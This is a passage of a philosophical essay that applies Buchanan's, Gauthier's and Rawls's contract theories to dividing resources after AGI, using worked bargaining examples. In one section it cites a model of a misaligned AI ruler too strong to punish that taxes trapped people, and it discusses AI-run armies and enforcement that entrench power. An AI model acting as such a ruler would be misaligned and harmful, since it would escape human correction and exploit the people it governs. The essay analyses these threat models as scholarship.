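This is awkward if renegotiation is also supposed to show which divisions are legitimate. In their introduction to the essay collection *Buchanan's Tensions*, Boettke and Stein describe the economist Randall Holcombe's worry that Buchanan seems to treat an order as justified whenever people prefer it to starting again from anarchy. By that standard, the more destructive a breakdown would be, the more unequal a justified order can be. If a breakdown after AGI could kill most of the parties, almost any division of the world's resources would count as justified.

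With more people, A's reason to concede depends on the government that enforces the contract. Buchanan imagines three people whose contract gives A 15 and the other two 7 each, though anarchy would now give each of them 6. As long as the government will reliably punish anyone who takes from A, A has no reason to concede. But governments may become reluctant to enforce a division that is far out of line with people's actual strength, and A may make concessions before that happens.

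The tenth chapter, *Beyond Pragmatism*, works through a similar bargain in dollars. A rich man owns an asset that earns $100,000 a year and pays half of it in tax. A poor man earns $5,000. The government spends the $50,000 so badly that the rich man gets only $10,000 of benefit from it and the poor man $20,000. Suppose the rich man gives the poor man a third of the asset, and in return the poor man agrees to abolish the tax and the spending. The rich man's income rises from $60,000 to $66,667 and the poor man's from $25,000 to $38,333.

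Someone might propose a similar deal for AI companies, with the public receiving a permanent block of shares in exchange for a constitutional limit on later taxes. The poor man in Buchanan's example has something to trade because he can vote for taxes on the rich, but someone without a vote in the founding would have no such claim to give up. The gain also comes entirely from ending the government's waste of $20,000. If the government spent that money well, the deal would produce no joint gain for the two men.

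### "We start from here"

Buchanan insists that none of this is a defence of the status quo. He says that almost everyone, himself included, would prefer some other arrangement. But people can only get to another arrangement from the one that exists, so every proposal for change must start there. The rights that exist now are also the only ones a government could enforce.

He then draws a much stronger conclusion, that basic rights should change only with the agreement of the people who hold them. He asks who else could impose a change, and where they would get the right to do so. He would apply this even to a division that arose from repeated violations of earlier agreements, which he says people must evaluate as if it were a legitimate contract.

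Change has to start from the existing division, but that does not mean everyone who benefits from the division may veto the change. Buchanan reasonably asks who has the right to impose a new division, and one could equally ask who gave the present holders the right to keep the old one. He would answer that they need no special right, because the alternative to agreement is a fight. The risk of a fight is a reason for caution, but it does not make the bargain fair, and it gives the least protection to people whom nobody is afraid to fight.

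A minimal framework might weaken the veto even on Buchanan's own terms. He defines a person's rights as expectations about others' behaviour that those others share. If an AI company expects to keep its data centres and everyone else expects the same, it has a right to them in this sense. But if the framework had made all large holdings explicitly provisional from the start, the company could not reasonably expect to keep them. Its provisional title would then be part of the status quo, though Buchanan does not consider such a case. It would be hard to keep people believing the title was provisional after the company had held it for thirty years.

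### Pateman's objection and the slaveholder's veto

In *Contract, the Individual and Slavery*, a chapter of *The Sexual Contract* (1988), the political theorist Carole Pateman attacks the first step of Buchanan's argument. She argues that he quietly reintroduces the assumption that people are roughly equal by nature. A and B have a reason to disarm each other only because neither can decisively defeat the other. Without that assumption, the strong would conquer the weak, disarm them by force and then make a contract in which the weak work for their keep. The original pact would create masters and slaves instead of equal citizens under impartial laws.

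Buchanan's argument needs less equality than this suggests. In his own example, A does five times as well as B in anarchy, and both still gain by disarming. B only has to be able to make A spend something on defence. But Pateman is right that the contract gets worse for B as that ability shrinks, and that nothing in the theory sets a lower limit. She also points out that the strong do not need force, because where inequality is severe, the weak always have some incentive to accept a bad contract, as a worker with no savings does when there is only one employer in town.

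In *Exchanges with and without the sword*, Meadowcroft (2023) defends Buchanan by arguing that Buchanan was trying to explain why unequal people make unequal agreements, and never said this made the agreements just. Pateman's example therefore confirms his explanation. This defence works, but it does not answer the second premise of the circularity objection. If the theory only predicts what the parties will accept, it gives no reason to think the result is legitimate.

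The problem is worse when Buchanan turns from explaining institutions to reforming them. He wanted reforms to have the consent of everyone whose rights they changed. Slaveholders have rights under a slave contract, so Meadowcroft and several earlier critics conclude that abolition would need their consent. Buchanan allowed reformers to ignore "unreasonable" people who blocked an improvement, but he meant people whose own rights the reform did not change, so this exception would not cover slaveholders.

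In practice, getting people's consent usually means compensating them. When Britain abolished slavery in its territories in 1833, the government paid the slaveholders, and some British families still benefit from that money. One can defend the payment as a way to avoid a war like the American one. But if slaveholders may also refuse every offer, requiring their consent lets them keep slavery going.

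Gauthier, who rejects the natural distribution as a starting point for bargaining, remarked that slaves would walk away if someone removed their chains. Buchanan replied in 1988 that a hard-headed analysis must compare slavery with the slave's feasible alternatives, and that if the master's presence makes an independent life impossible, there is no benchmark for calling the slave coerced. On this reasoning, a party can make an agreement non-coercive by destroying the other side's alternatives before the talks begin. If a company bought up every competing source of computing power and then offered the world a contract, that contract would also count as non-coercive.

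### A right to leave

Meadowcroft repairs this by adding a *right of exit*, which lets people leave an arrangement they find intolerable without the consent of those who benefit from it. He borrows the idea from the liberal philosophers Chandran Kukathas and Robert Nozick. The test of an institution would be whether its members would stay if they could leave. Slavery fails this test, so the slaveholder loses his veto over abolition.

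Buchanan would have objected that this imposes an outside value on the parties. Meadowcroft answers that the right is already implicit in Buchanan's account of everyday life. People who queue in a supermarket or leave each other's wallets alone are recognising rights without needing a constitution to create them, and putting someone in chains violates the same kind of right. His repair would let a government free slaves without their masters' consent but would not give it a general power to rearrange property.

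This blocks the worst contracts, but its value depends on where people can go. Meadowcroft leaves open whether anyone has a duty to admit or rescue them. Thompson (2025) shows how much this matters in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, which models people living under a misaligned AI too strong for any government to punish. The reasoning would apply equally to a human ruler.

Suppose the ruler can seize 10 units of goods this year, after which people flee to a rival and the ruler gets only 2 a year. If the ruler instead takes 6 every year, people stay. Seizing everything gains the ruler 4 now and loses it 4 in each later year, so it will hold back if it values next year's goods at least half as much as this year's. In this version, the existence of a rival protects people, because without one they could not threaten to leave.

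People trapped under a single ruler may fare better than expected, since a patient ruler will tax them lightly enough that they keep producing. But the ruler gives them nothing in return, and they can do nothing about it. In Thompson's last case, they regain some leverage by refusing to produce a surplus until the ruler pays in advance. All of this assumes that the ruler wants what people make. Thompson thinks it might, because even an AI that was better than people at mining zinc could have more valuable things to do. People would then have some work, but Thompson's argument does not show that it would pay for the land and energy they need to live.

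A right of exit therefore does little for a country that depends on one AI provider, or for a person with no land or income outside the system. To have a real choice, the country would need other providers, and the person would need enough to live on after leaving. Guaranteeing either would mean deciding part of the distribution before the talks, which Buchanan's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

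### Capital that can defend itself

Buchanan distinguishes between what people can do and what they own. A strong or clever person would remain so in anarchy, although he notes that a concertmaster's skill might be worthless there. Someone who had inherited a factory would probably lose it. Owners of non-human capital should therefore be the most anxious about a breakdown into anarchy and the most willing to make concessions in a new contract. He suggests this is one reason the heirs of rich families so often talk about justice.

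He wrote this in 1975 and said nothing about AI, so any application to AGI is an inference. With AGI, the distinction may reverse. A factory cannot fight, but a company's AI systems might operate drones, watch for intruders and shut down an attacker's networks. Human skills would be worth less, both in the economy and in a fight. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum post, argues more generally that AI able to replace workers makes machines and data centres more important relative to people, and leaves existing powers more entrenched.

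The rich have never been able to defend their property alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that even dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would end this dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make protest much less effective. According to the essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, governments share wealth partly because a rich economy needs an educated and fairly independent workforce, and cheap AI labour would remove much of the pressure to share.

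As Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith describe in *The Paradox of Power*, poorer parties often gain ground on richer ones in a conflict because they have less to lose by fighting and put a larger share of their resources into it. In the example with 20 units of effort against 4, A started with five times as much as B but finished with less than one and a half times as much. Poorer parties lose this advantage when fighting is decisive enough. If m is 4 instead of 1, A and B end up with about 11.8 and 1.6 units. B would then rather keep its own 4 units than fight, and A would no longer have to give B resources to keep the peace. If they split the gains from disarming equally, B would end up with about 6.9 units instead of 10.7.

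If AI makes fighting more decisive in this way, A no longer has a reason to concede. The earlier contract gives A 15 units and B 7. If A comes to believe that anarchy would now leave A with 12 and B with nothing, an equal split of the surplus from those fallbacks gives A 17 and B 5. A then has no reason to offer a contract that gives A 13 and B 9, and by Buchanan's logic, A would ask for a new contract with better terms.

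Weaker parties should therefore want to settle while the strong still need them. But promises made under a temporary threat may not outlast it. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), an elite concedes just enough to prevent a revolt, and its promise is credible only if institutions such as the vote make it hard to withdraw. A transfer of shares or a constitutional right would serve the same purpose, as long as whoever commands the automated police keeps obeying the constitution.

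Enforcement by AI could also prevent the concessions Buchanan was counting on. He thought that, ideally, people might program enforcement mechanically in advance, and MacAskill's proposal for an AGI that guards a constitution is close to this. But in the three-person example, A concedes because A fears the government will become unwilling to protect A's 15 units. With a programmed enforcer, A would have no such fear, so the division could stay at 15, 7 and 7 for as long as the machines ran, however much the parties' strength had changed.

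All this applies to whoever controls the AI systems, who may not be their legal owners. A pension fund with shares in an AI company could not use the company's drones. In a breakdown its shares would be worth even less than the inherited factory, because the people with the passwords could ignore the fund. A country that has paid for data centres on someone else's territory would be in the same position. Such owners would still have Buchanan's reason to trade some of their claims for a more secure settlement.

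Controllers of AI might also have reason to fear each other. Two governments with equally good AI weapons could ruin each other, and would gain from disarming just as A and B do. Buchanan expected contracts to begin in small groups and gradually include more people, but the two governments would have no reason to include anyone who could neither help nor hurt them.

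## Gauthier: removing gains made at others' expense before bargaining starts

Under Buchanan's contract, B gets less because A is good at raiding. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, wants the parties to correct for this before they bargain. In chapter 7, he allows each party to start bargaining with only what it could have acquired without taking advantage of anyone else. This rules out starting from the natural distribution. It also rules out the economist John Harsanyi's choice, the *threat point*, which is what the parties would get if each carried out its most effective threat.

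Suppose A and B, from the 22-unit example, could get 8 and 6 units on their own if neither raided the other. In anarchy they get 10 and 2, so A gains 2 units from raiding and B loses 4. If they bargain from 8 and 6 instead, the surplus is 8, and an equal split gives them 12 and 10.

| Starting point | Fallbacks (A, B) | Agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats carried out | 9, 0 | 15.5, 6.5 |
| Anarchy | 10, 2 | 15, 7 |
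| No one takes advantage | 8, 6 | 12, 10 |

A still ends up with more than B, because A is better at supporting itself, but the gap shrinks from 8 units to 2. Gauthier is trying to show that morality follows from rational self-interest, so he has to give A a selfish reason to accept 3 units less, rather than appeal to A's sympathy for B.

### What counts as taking advantage

John Locke thought people could take land from the commons if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier turns this into the *Lockean proviso*, a general rule about how people may treat each other. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes its central formulation: the proviso "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". The one exception is for people who could not otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves.

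Under Gauthier's proviso, one person worsens another's situation if she leaves him worse off than he would have been in her absence. If Marta steals Jonas's catch, he is worse off than if she did not exist, and she is better off than if he did not exist, so she violates the proviso. If she sees his boat sinking and sails past, he is no worse off than he would have been without her, so the proviso allows her failure to help.

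Gauthier's example is a pair of fishers on a river. Suppose the upstream fisher can dump waste in the water, which leaves the two of them with 10 and 2 units, or cart it away, which leaves them with 8 and 9. Dumping makes the downstream fisher 7 units worse off. But the upstream fisher would have dumped the waste and had 10 units even if nobody lived downstream, and so gains nothing from having a neighbour. Torek (1994) explains in *Liberties, Not Rights* that the dumping does not violate the proviso if the two have no other dealings. Once they hope to trade or cooperate, Gauthier requires each to prevent or compensate for any loss they cause the other. The upstream fisher will then cart the waste away, giving up 2 units, instead of paying 7 in compensation.

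### From bare hands to a fenced field

Gauthier uses the proviso to build up rights in stages. People start with an exclusive right to their own bodies and abilities, since anyone who forced them to work would gain by making them worse off. The proviso also covers what they make. If Marta plants a field and Jonas takes the crop, he profits from her work and leaves her worse off than if he had never existed. He may still take it if he fully compensates her for her loss. If she planned to eat the crop and it was worth 10 to her, he owes her 10, even if she could have charged him 15 as its owner.

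Gauthier turns to full ownership last. Eve lives on an island that several families farm in common, and she wants to fence off a plot. If nobody can take her harvest, she has reason to farm intensively and can live on less land than before. The others may be better off too, because they have more land per family and can trade with her. Gauthier concludes that Eve takes advantage of no one by fencing the plot, but that anyone who tore down the fence would be taking advantage of her.

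These rights allow great inequality. Gauthier imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes on sixteen islands, one for each combination of clever or stupid, strong or weak, energetic or lazy, and well or badly supplied. He agrees that the distribution is arbitrary, but he thinks the luckiest Crusoe owes the unluckiest nothing, because neither has made the other worse off. By this standard, a country with excellent chip engineers and a sunny desert for its solar panels could bring all of that advantage to a founding deliberation after AGI.

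### Equal concessions

Once the fallbacks are fixed, each party claims the most it could get while leaving the other its fallback. A claims 22 − 6 = 16 and B claims 22 − 8 = 14. They cannot both have this, so they make concessions, which Gauthier measures as a fraction of what each stood to gain:

relative concession = (claim − final share) / (claim − fallback)

His rule, *minimax relative concession*, selects the agreement that minimizes the largest share of a possible gain that any party gives up. If A ends with 12 units and B with 10, each gives up 4 of the 8 units it could have gained, or one half. If they end with 13 and 9, B gives up five eighths. When two parties can transfer goods one for one, each could gain the whole surplus, so the rule always splits it equally.

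Braithwaite's musicians cannot trade enjoyment one for one. The rule gives Luke 4 evenings in 11 because each man then concedes 7/22 of what he could have gained, and any other schedule would make one of them concede more.

With three or more parties, some can improve their terms by joining forces before they bargain. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) gives an example in which three people can choose between a scheme that gives each of them 2 and one that gives them 3, 3 and 1.5. If they bargain as individuals, each has a fallback of zero and a claim of 4. The equal scheme gives everyone half of what they stood to gain, and the rule selects it.

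Now suppose the first two form an alliance that would earn them 1 each without the third person. Their fallbacks rise to 1 and their claims to 5, so equal payment would give each of them only a quarter of their possible gain. The unequal scheme gives each of them half and the third person three eighths. The smallest relative gain is now larger under the unequal scheme, so the rule selects it. The proviso seems to permit this, because the third person is no worse off than if the other two did not exist. Two leading AI powers could do the same by signing a treaty before inviting anyone else.

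Pairs of people might also get around the proviso itself by working together. The 1988 essay *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* describes two people who take turns hosting dinner parties so that the other can extort money from an unsuspecting guest, without either of them violating the proviso.

### The slaves who stopped working

Gauthier uses a parable to explain why A should give up the gains from raiding. The masters in a slave society spend heavily on overseers and whips. Both sides would gain if the slaves worked willingly, since the masters would save this money and the slaves would escape the beatings. They agree to this, and the masters put away the whips. The former slaves then stop working, because only the threat of the whip had made them serve.

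Buchanan's contract has the same weakness. Suppose A and B agree on 15 and 7 units, and after both disarm, B hands over 3 units less than it promised. A could go back to raiding, but that would leave it with 10 units instead of 12. Gauthier calls the threat of a return to anarchy unreal because it would benefit no one. But B has the same difficulty if A insists on all 15 units, since B must then choose between 7 and the 2 it would get in anarchy. The argument shows that a split of 15 and 7 is insecure, but not that 12 and 10 is any more secure. Torek grants that rational people would refuse to bargain from a coercive starting point but denies that they would have to adopt Gauthier's starting point.

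Gauthier also relies on reputation. People can usually tell what sort of partner they are dealing with. If they refuse all unfair terms, a party that demands more than its share will find nobody to cooperate with. Koons takes up a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found in this argument. Refusing an unfair offer deters exploitation, which benefits everyone, but only the person who refuses loses the deal. In one version, two people get 2 each if they both refuse to deal with exploiters and 1 each if neither refuses. If only one refuses, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each therefore does better by dealing with exploiters, whatever the other does.

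Koons's solution is for people to shun both those who demand unfair terms and those who accept them. Small countries could do this by refusing to trade with any country that signed a one-sided contract with an AI company. But a boycott can enforce almost any standard of fairness that enough people share, including one that starts from anarchy.

One might reply that a standard based on anarchy would encourage everyone to arm before the talks. Koons answers that the parties could estimate how each would do in anarchy with only its natural strength and talents, ignoring any weapons it had built. Nobody would then gain by arming, but B would still get poor terms because it is weak.

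In his 1988 reply to Gauthier, Buchanan shared Gauthier's liberal ideals and thought Gauthier had largely succeeded in arguing that people should live by them. He denied only that Gauthier had derived them from rational choice. Judging by these arguments, Buchanan was right. A may have good moral reasons to accept 12 units, but if A has no interest in morality, A could reasonably hold out for more.

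Gauthier applies the proviso only as far as each party still does better than it would without cooperation. A gets 10 units in anarchy, so accepting 12 is a gain. If AI made fighting so decisive that anarchy would leave A with 13 units and B with none, A would have no reason to settle for 12. The proviso would then have to give way, so it protects B less as A's advantage in fighting grows.

Gauthier also accepts that ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology can sustain cooperation without the proviso. He expects such arrangements to be unstable, but after AGI a technological lead might last a very long time. The masters in the parable also needed the slaves' work, whereas a company with enough robots would not need anyone to work for it willingly.

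### Rules that ignore threats

Writers on the AI alignment forums have tried to remove the advantage of threats by changing the bargaining rule. According to the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, several standard solutions derive each party's payoff from contests between two coalitions, in which each tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponents'. Such a rule rewards parties for inventing better ways to hurt others.

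Suppose the upstream fisher could also poison the river, which would leave the upstream fisher with 9 and the downstream fisher with −5. Poisoning is worse for the upstream fisher than dumping, but it widens the gap between their payoffs from 8 to 14, so it becomes the fallback. Their highest joint payoff is 17, which they get by carting the waste away. Splitting the surplus over the fallback equally gives the upstream fisher 15.5 and the downstream fisher 1.5.

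Under a newer rule, the *ROSE value*, the poison makes no difference. When one party acts and the other can only pay, the payer offers just enough to match what the actor would get from its favourite action. The upstream fisher's favourite is dumping, which is worth 10, so they get 10 and 7, apart from a token payment to close the deal. In this simple case, the ROSE value is provably the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that a costless weapon must not change the outcome. The problem is harder when both sides can act, and more elaborate threats may still work.

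The proviso, which gives the pair 8 and 9, does more for the downstream fisher than ignoring threats does. The upstream fisher dumps waste because it is convenient, not to extort money, so ignoring threats leaves the upstream fisher's advantage in place. A company whose data centre drained a town's reservoir for cooling water would have the same kind of advantage over the town.

The ROSE value also gives a poor deal to people who invest before they bargain. If a baker has spent $1 on ingredients and can only give the loaf to one customer or throw it away, the customer owes a cent. The baker should have agreed on $1.01 before baking. Here delay hurts the party that has built something, though an AI company with a finished data centre would rarely have only one customer.

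### Who owns what nobody made

Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that it creates property. Suppose one farmer takes the best land and another is left with poorer soil. The second may take some of the first farmer's crop without paying, up to the amount she lost, because she would have had the better land without him. Torek then supposes that the crop is corn and that she is allergic to it. She may still take the corn, burn it on her own field to recover the minerals, and then plant wheat. She has made him worse off, but she is no better off than if he had never existed.

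The proviso does not justify Eve's fence either. Torek argues that only actions can violate the proviso, whereas Gauthier asks whether a duty on everyone else to keep off Eve's land would violate it. Suppose the others have been keeping out, and Proudhon takes part of Eve's harvest but compensates her for the whole loss. She is no worse off. The neighbours may lose a chance to trade with her, but he gains nothing from them. He has not violated the proviso, so it gives her no exclusive right to the land. Torek concludes that people would have wide liberties to use natural resources but few rights to stop others from doing the same.

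This matters for space. Suppose A's rockets reach a metal-rich asteroid first. B is worse off than if A had never existed, because B would have got there eventually. But A is no better off than if B had never existed, so A has not taken advantage of B. By the same reasoning, B may land on the asteroid and take metal that A has not yet mined. Neither owns the asteroid, but B must leave A the value of the work A has done.

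The proviso therefore neither forbids "seizers keepers" nor supports it. If both parties are free to grab the metal, how much each gets depends on speed and strength, as it does in Buchanan's anarchy. The effect on the final division could be large. Suppose 4 of A's 8 fallback units come from metal that B could have mined just as well. If the parties put that metal in the common pot instead, the fallbacks become 4 and 6, the surplus rises to 12, and A and B end up with 10 and 12 rather than 12 and 10.

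Gauthier could defend A's claim with the argument he makes for Eve, that private ownership leaves nobody worse off than common use did. No one uses asteroids today, so a company could claim all of them without leaving anyone with less than they have now. The claim would fail if we instead compared people's situation under it with what they could have done with the asteroids in fifty years. This difficulty doesn't arise on Eve's island, because the other families already farm it.

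### Training on other people's work

AI companies have clearly benefited from other people's writing and pictures, since their models would be far worse without that work. It is less clear that they have made those people worse off. An illustrator still has her drawings after a company copies them. But if she then loses a third of her customers to the resulting model, she is worse off than if the company did not exist, and the company seems to have taken advantage of her.

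The remedy could still be small. If she used to earn €40,000 a year and now earns €28,000, full compensation is €12,000 a year, however much her drawings added to the value of the model. A novelist whose books were just as useful, but whose sales held up, would get nothing. A warehouse worker who lost his job to a robot would also get nothing if the company had learned nothing from him.

The answer also depends on whether we imagine one person absent or a whole group. The model would have been almost exactly as good without this illustrator, so the company has gained almost nothing from her, but the model could hardly have drawn at all without any illustrators. The proviso's comparison removes one individual at a time, which favours the company, while a union of illustrators would want to remove the whole group.

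### Whose absence, and which facts

The river example depends on this choice of baseline. If the upstream fisher had never existed, the downstream fisher would have 9 units. If the upstream fisher exists but the two make no agreement, the downstream fisher has 2. Measured against the second baseline, dumping makes nobody worse off, and the downstream fisher must pay to stop it. Gauthier's baseline, the first, is better for victims but hard to apply to larger cases, since nobody can say, for example, how rich India would be today if Britain had never existed.

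It is also unclear which of their present advantages the parties should bring to the bargain. An AI company alone on an island would have no chips, no electricity grid and no text to train on. If parties could bring only what they could have managed without cooperation, the company's fallback would be close to zero, and so would nearly everyone else's. An equal split of the surplus would then give almost equal shares. If they could bring everything they had acquired through ordinary trade, the fallbacks would mostly reproduce the existing distribution. The proviso rules out theft on both readings, but the choice between them would probably affect the outcome more than excluding all stolen property would.

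Lehning objects that a theory of morals by agreement should let people agree on their rights. In Gauthier's theory, they start bargaining with talents and rights that nobody has bargained over. Lehning would add an earlier contract to define those rights. But the parties to that contract would also need a starting point, which brings back the justificatory circle. To avoid it, Gauthier needs a reason for the proviso that does not depend on any agreement.

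One reason Gauthier offers for the proviso is that a person who did not know who she was would choose it, because she could not count on being the one who took advantage of others. Lehning points out that her ignorance only stops her from choosing rules that favor herself. Once people apply those rules, the talented and the lucky still have all their advantages when they bargain.

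## Rawls: choosing principles without knowing one's own holdings

Gauthier used ignorance to defend one rule and then let people bargain with everything they had, but the philosopher John Rawls made people ignorant during the agreement itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined them choosing the basic principles of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they are or what they own. They cannot use their holdings as bargaining power, because nobody knows which holdings are theirs.

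### What the parties know

Rawls calls this imagined meeting the *original position*. The people in it do not know their class, wealth, intelligence, strength or religion. They also do not know what they want from life, whether they enjoy taking risks, how rich their society is, or which generation they belong to.

The parties do know general facts, such as how economies work and how people tend to behave. They also know that resources are limited and that people's aims conflict. Since they cannot tell what they will want, they try to secure primary goods, which are useful for almost any purpose. Rawls lists these as rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

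Rawls gives the example of a man who knows he is wealthy and argues that taxes for welfare are unjust. A man who knew he was poor would probably argue the opposite. Behind the veil of ignorance, neither can tell which position would suit him. Holding out for better terms or forming an alliance would be pointless, because no one would know which terms to demand. Rawls concludes that the parties have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense". Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, any one of them would make the same choice as the whole group.

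According to Rawls, people can enter the original position at any time, without forgetting anything, by arguing only for what they could support without the facts it hides. At a founding after AGI, a delegate from a rocket company could not defend "first to land keeps the asteroid" on the ground that the company would land first. Rawls also bars principles that contain proper names or "rigged definite descriptions", so the company could not ask for special rights for any firm that had landed a hundred reusable rockets.

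Rawls admits that the veil fails in one case. The parties know that they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. He therefore also requires them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This exception would be very large after AGI, because the founders would know that almost everyone who will ever depend on the resources they are dividing will live after them. Hiding the founders' individual identities from them would not stop them from dividing the stars among themselves.

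### What is wrong with threat advantage

Rawls holds that any conception of justice must rank conflicting claims, and that the ranking must depend on facts about people other than their social position or their ability to intimidate. Trial by combat produces a ranking but fails the second requirement. Rawls says that people accept principles of justice in order to avoid appeals to force and cunning, and so "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

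Rawls was criticising Braithwaite's division of the evenings between two musicians. He changes the instruments so that Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Braithwaite's method would then let Matthew play whenever he likes. Rawls had already used this example in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), where he accepted that such calculations might describe how amoral egoists behave but denied that they could explain what fairness is. In 1971 he added that they lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

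Most readers will agree with the remark, but it is harder to say why it is true. Rawls cannot appeal to the meaning of the word "justice", because he also says that definitions cannot settle fundamental questions. Bargaining power routinely influences wage negotiations, and few people think all the resulting contracts are unjust. Rawls also describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. If everyone is supposed to gain from cooperating, the terms may have to give more to people who would do well without cooperating.

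The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished two traditions of thinking about justice. In *justice as mutual advantage*, just terms leave every party better off than it would be without an agreement, which gives even the strong a reason to comply. Buchanan and Gauthier belong to this tradition. In *justice as impartiality*, just terms are ones people could accept from a standpoint that gives nobody's interests extra weight.

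Mutual advantage and impartiality can support the same division. In the 22-unit example, both allow a split of 11 units each, since A would get only 10 in anarchy. If better weapons raised that to 12, the equal split would leave A 1 unit worse off than anarchy. A defender of mutual advantage would then have to offer A at least 12, but a defender of impartiality would say that A's new weapons are no reason for B to have less.

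In his later work, Rawls argued that his opponents were measuring advantage from the wrong baseline. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him as writing that fair conditions "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time". Rawls measures everyone's gain from an equal division rather than from their current holdings. This is consistent, but anyone who thinks threats might be relevant will also doubt that equality is the right baseline.

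Rawls gives a better argument in his 1958 paper. He says that people in a fair arrangement can face one another openly and defend their positions by principles that each can expect the others to accept. The fact that A is better armed explains why B gave in, but it gives B no reason to think that A ought to have 15 units, or to let A keep them once the weapons stop working. This seems right as an account of justice, though it does not give A a selfish reason to be just. Theories of mutual advantage are more useful for finding such a reason, where one exists.

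Rawls also kept part of the older tradition, and Barry thought this was a mistake. Following David Hume, Rawls says that questions of justice arise among people of roughly similar powers, none of whom can dominate the rest. Taken literally, this condition would mean that if one company could dominate everybody after AGI, its treatment of them would no longer be a matter of justice, and they would lose the protection of the principles when they needed it most. Rawls could drop the condition without much damage to his theory, because people who did not know whether they were strong or weak would still want protection from the strong.

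### Maximin and average utility

A group with no bargaining power still has to choose a division. Suppose a society consists of two equal halves, and its members can choose among four economic systems:

| System | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Small differences in pay | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Large differences in pay | 16 | 7 | 11.5 |
| No redistribution | 20 | 4 | 12 |

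Output rises down the table because, as Rawls assumes, higher pay encourages people to train and to work harder.

John Harsanyi had proposed a choice behind something like a veil in 1953. He argued that people with no reason to think one position more likely than another should treat all of them as equally likely. In a society of *n* people, a chooser can then expect:

expected utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

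This is the average utility of everyone in the society. If the figures in the table measure utility, Harsanyi's chooser picks the system without redistribution. If they measure money, the chooser may pick a more equal one, since extra money usually matters less to someone who already has a lot.

Harsanyi's rule may give people no reason to change a division that results from a threat. Suppose two people compare Buchanan's split, in which A gets 15 units and B gets 7, with an equal split, without knowing which of them is A. Each can expect 11 units either way. If a unit is worth the same to everyone, they have no reason to prefer the equal split, even though A's 15 units depend on how well A fights.

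Rawls thinks people behind the veil would be more cautious and use the *maximin* rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In the table, that is the system with small differences in pay, because its worse-off half gets 10. Rawls uses this reasoning to support equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Within those limits he adds the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

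He agrees that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thinks it makes sense when three conditions hold:

1. People have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The maximin choice guarantees something they can live with, so they care little about getting more.
3. Every alternative could turn out in a way they could not accept.

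Rawls later said that the second and third conditions matter most. People choose basic principles only once, and the choice affects their whole lives. Under a principle of average utility, someone could lose their freedom of religion because others would gain more in total from restricting it.

That is a good argument for basic liberties and a guaranteed minimum, but a much weaker one for the difference principle. Suppose people need 6 units for a decent life, and the system with large differences in pay gives everyone at least 7. By choosing it over the system with small differences, they risk losing 3 units for an equal chance of gaining 4, and either result gives them enough for a decent life. Rawls considered a rule of this kind, which maximises the average above a social minimum, the strongest rival to his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that maximin is not a rational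 way to choose between the two rules, so Rawls needs other arguments for the difference principle.

AGI might weaken the case for maximin further. If even the poorest people would live in comfort under every system, none of the possible incomes would be unacceptable, though some of the political systems still might be. AGI might also make the difference principle far more demanding. Rawls allows unequal pay because it draws out effort and skill, but pay has no such effect on AI systems. The principle would require nearly equal shares if owners would build just as many data centres for a much smaller return, but it might allow them to keep a great deal if they would otherwise stop building. People behind the veil may know any general fact about economics, but nobody yet knows how owners would respond to smaller returns.

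### What groups chose in the laboratory

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that Rawls and Harsanyi could not have settled their dispute by reasoning alone, because a group reaches agreement by give and take, which one person may be unable to predict. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), they and Cheryl Eavey had already tested Rawls's predictions that people behind a veil would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle.

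Groups of five students discussed four ways to distribute income: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximising the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. If they chose a guaranteed minimum, they also had to set its level. After they had agreed, the experimenters assigned each student an income class by lot and paid them accordingly.

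The book reports these experiments together with later ones, including a replication in Poland. The groups reached unanimous agreement, as Rawls had predicted, but only about one in a hundred chose the difference principle, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. Nearly four in five chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and about one in eight chose the highest average income alone.

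Other experiments have found little support for the difference principle. In one by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, only about 14% of participants behaved as it requires. However, participants gave more weight to the worst-off when their choice affected other people as well as themselves, so they were not only insuring themselves against bad luck.

These results suggest that the parties to a founding could agree early on a guaranteed minimum. They are less encouraging about agreement on the rest of the division, since a minimum of 7 units is compatible with an average of 8 or of 800. The students also had no existing holdings to give up, since their incomes were drawn by lot, whereas some parties to a post-AGI founding may already own data centres.

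### A contract nobody signed

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone. Even if Jonas would have sold Marta his boots for 20 euros last winter, she has no right to take them today and leave him the money. Similarly, a country that would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to share its AI income has not actually promised to share it.

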